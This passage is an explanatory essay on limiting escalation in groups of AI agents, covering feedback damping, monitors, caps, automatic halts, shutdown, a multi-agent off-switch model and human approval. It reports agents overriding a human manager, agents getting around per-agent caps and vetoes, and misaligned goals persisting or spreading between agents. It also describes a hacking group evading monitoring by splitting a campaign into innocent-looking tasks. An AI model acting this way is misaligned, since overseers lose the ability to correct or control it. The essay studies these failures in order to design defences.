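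A shared goal isn't enough to make a group one agent in this sense. Suppose two agents each earn 2 points if both choose B, 1 point if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. A single agent making both choices would pick B twice, but two separate agents can get stuck on A because neither gains by switching alone.

The method describes settled behaviour, so it is less suited to a team that is still learning or whose strategies cycle. To use it, someone must also change the agents' circumstances and guess what form the group's goal takes. A group can also escalate without becoming one agent. For example, programs that all retry at the same time can overload a server, although no collective goal explains their behaviour.

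### Weakening the feedback

Removing old signals limits feedback, as when pheromone evaporates from an ant trail. A company could do this by deleting posts from a message board after a fixed time. If each visible post prompts 0.3 new ones an hour, a post that stays up for ten hours has a gain of 3. Deleting it after two hours cuts the gain to 0.6. But this also deletes warnings and corrections, and agents may keep copies of posts elsewhere. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that auditing or disabling memory is not enough to stop a misaligned agent from passing its goal to a later one.

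Honeybees also use a signal that actively curbs recruitment. When a swarm needs a new home, scouts advertise possible sites by dancing, which recruits more scouts. In 2012 Thomas Seeley and colleagues reported an experiment in which swarms chose between two identical nest boxes. Scouts from one box butted their heads against bees dancing for the other and gave a short buzz. Dancers that received this stop signal became more likely to stop dancing. In the researchers' model, such signals keep a swarm from staying split between equally good sites.

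That kind of signal can also help a majority take over, since it silences the losing side. A team needs a signal that opposes the dangerous activity itself. Bees have one too. James Nieh reported in 2010 that foragers who had been attacked at a feeding place gave stop signals to nestmates advertising it. If each dance recruits 1.5 more dancers and stop signals halve its length, the gain falls to about 0.75. But a mistaken signal can stop good work, and a signal does little if agents can ignore it, as some did with the vetoes on the July message board.

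Random and growing delays prevent retries from arriving together. If 300 programs each wait a random time of up to one second before retrying, about 300 requests still arrive in that second, too many for a server that can handle 100. Doubling the maximum wait after each failure lowers the rate to about 150 a second and then to 75, which the server can handle. Ethernet networks have used this method since the 1970s. The delays slow recovery from brief faults, and a program that ignores the rule gains an advantage over those that follow it, so the server may have to enforce it. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on such rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' prompts, their motivations and the model's willingness to cooperate.

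Another way to limit escalation is to have agents record a judgement before they see anyone else's. In the earlier example of a cascade, the group's error rate falls from about 16% to 2.6% if the first 21 agents decide privately and everyone else follows their majority. This causes delay and duplicates work. It also doesn't remove an error that all the agents share, such as the July agents' mistaken belief about the scorer.

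Using different models can reduce shared errors, especially between agents and the monitors that check them. Suppose 1% of an agent's acts are harmful. If a monitor misses 10% of the harmful acts, 0.1% of all acts are harmful and go undetected. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and misses 60% because it makes the same mistakes, that figure rises to 0.6%. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family and says few monitors currently meet this standard. However, a different model may be less accurate, and leading models from rival companies share many errors.

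### Caps and automatic halts

A cap limits how far escalation can go, but it doesn't weaken the feedback that drives it. It may apply to the number of agents, their spending or the requests they send. The cap has to cover the whole group, because 300 agents limited to ten requests a minute each can still send 3,000 a minute in total. Limits on single agents are also easy to get round if agents can pass work to one another, as they did on the July message board. If activity grows by 20% a minute, raising a cap tenfold delays the moment it takes effect by only about 13 minutes. A low cap is safer, but it also stops large jobs that need many agents.

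An automatic halt stops the group when its behaviour passes a threshold, which the independent baseline helps to set. In the company's test, 200 agents without contact would produce five or more departures about once in 17,000 runs, so a halt at five would rarely stop such a group by chance. Waiting for a person to investigate could allow further escalation, because activity that grows by 20% a minute increases sixfold in ten minutes. An alert alone does not ensure that a run stops. The OpenAI staff who followed one up in June advised letting the run continue.

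Stock exchanges have long used automatic halts, but these may encourage people to rush to act before the halt begins. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had stopped trading on two days. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before trading halted. Agents that can see a halt coming might likewise hurry to finish what they are doing.

### Stopping a group and stopping its members

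Switching off one agent may not stop what the group is doing. Other agents can take over its work, and agents that join later can still read its notes. For example, removing the first coordinator on the July board might not have prevented the attack.

If a behaviour has gain g and an operator switches off a random share f of the agents, the gain falls to about g(1 − f). The behaviour dies out only if f is greater than 1 − 1/g, which is about 17% for a gain of 1.2 and about 67% for a gain of 3. The formula assumes that nobody replaces the stopped agents. A partial stop can also be dangerous, for example if one of two robots carrying a hospital bed switches off on a ramp.

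A full shutdown has to include shared files, scheduled programs and messages, or the next agents may pick up where the others left off. An agent's summary of its own work can also carry a problem forward. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent's misaligned goals persisted after it had summarized its earlier context several times. An evaluation of how misalignment continues in this way is in development.

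### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, including being switched off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are each corrigible on their own can stop being corrigible as a group, even when they all receive the same payoff.

Their starting point is a single agent that can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. It is unsure how good the act would be. The person knows the true value but sometimes makes the wrong choice. If the agent's estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait when

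|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

Here β measures how erratically the person chooses. An uncertain agent gains from asking someone who knows more, but a confident agent expects to lose more from that person's mistakes than it would gain from the advice.

In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can approve or stop them. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the two campaigns when each runs alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. Since 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5, each agent would wait if the other were switched off. The table shows agent 1's expected value for each combination.

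| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Switch off | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

Unless agent 2 switches off, agent 1 does best by launching. If it waited, the manager might run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 estimates would lose money. When agent 1 launches, agent 2 does best by launching too, so both override the manager.

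The formula for a single agent explains the change. If agent 2 launches, agent 1's campaign changes the total by 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂). Agent 1 expects this change to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit for waiting is only 0.16. Agent 1 is now too confident to wait.

If the values of the two campaigns added up, agent 1's contribution would be u₁ whatever agent 2 did, and both agents would wait. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this additive case a group of any size is corrigible exactly when all its members are. The result can fail when the values are even slightly non-additive. If each agent expects 0.4 from its own campaign and running both adds a fixed 0.15, an agent whose partner launches expects to add 0.55, above the limit of 0.5.

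The model makes strong assumptions. The agents choose at the same moment, cannot talk, know each other's beliefs and can override the manager. In the example, they also disagree sharply about which campaign is good, and sharing their evidence might remove the disagreement. If the manager always picked the best available option, waiting would never be worse than launching. The result proves that testing agents one at a time cannot guarantee a corrigible group, but not that such failures are common in practice. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* finds that even with a single agent, small changes to a related model's assumptions, such as making human feedback costly, can make the agent resist correction.

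### Human approval

The advertising agents could override the manager because nothing stopped them from launching. Software that blocks a launch until a person approves it would prevent this. Approval is most valuable for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending an email to outsiders.

The main drawback of requiring human approval is the time it takes. If 1,200 agents each ask for approval every ten minutes, 120 requests arrive every minute. At 30 seconds per request, reviewing them takes 60 people. If only irreversible acts need approval, and they make up one request in 100, one person can review them in about 36 seconds of every minute, but someone has to decide in advance which acts are irreversible.

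A reviewer who checks each act separately can also miss their combined effect. Letting one robot into the hospital's short corridor is harmless, but letting in 100 causes a jam. Anderson describes a hacking group that deliberately exploited this weakness, getting past Anthropic's monitoring by splitting a spying campaign into innocent-looking tasks for different Claude agents. A reviewer therefore needs to see the agents' total activity as well as the latest request.

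### How easily misaligned ideas spread

Limits on an agent's actions may come too late if misaligned ideas have already spread through the group. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave some agents such ideas and observed whether the others adopted them. Some agents that adopted an idea wrote files to preserve it or help it spread. In one case study, these agents escalated to running a network command in only 1 of 20 trials. Agents also schemed about others fairly often, including in pairs where neither had started with the idea.

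Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues found the spread easy to mitigate at present. He questions how far this applies outside the laboratory, because it is hard to choose ideas that would arise and spread in a working swarm. An idea supplied by an experimenter may be easier to recognise than one that agents develop while working on a task. The July agents' theory about the scorer, for example, looked like useful technical advice. Anderson adds that influence through subliminal associations would be much harder to filter than explicit ideas.

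Redwood Research argues that training may also make subagents more open to persuasion by peers in general, because it discourages them from ignoring other agents' instructions or tactics. Its article *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* suggests that training models to be honest and follow firm rules could help, as could better tools for inspecting their reasoning. Testing a model's values only at the end of training would miss problems that start during use. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) proposes steering agents with traits such as cooperativeness, but studies them in competitive games, where the pressures differ from those in a team with one goal.

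### What damping gives up

Isolating agents would block many of these routes, but it would also prevent them from helping one another. Anthropic compared collaboration with isolation by having Claude agents search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. In one version, 45 agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. In the other, agents worked independently, each on a section of code chosen in advance.

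With Mythos Preview, the connected agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 9.9 per million), while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3.2 per million). However, the independent agents were confined to the core code, and about half of the connected agents' findings were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw.

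The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, and the connected agents missed nine that the independent ones found. Running both would catch more than either alone. The connected agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and strict isolation would make those tools and that expertise harder to share. Anderson expects coordination to be more valuable in real attacks than in this search, because attackers can combine weaknesses in different parts of a system. Defenders who isolate their agents could lose the same advantage when they need to connect clues from different parts of a system.

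The comparison doesn't show how much the forum contributed, because the connected agents could also choose where to search. A fairer baseline would give 45 agents the same freedom and the same 27 million tokens, but no contact with each other. The difference between what the two groups found would show how much agents miss when they work in isolation.
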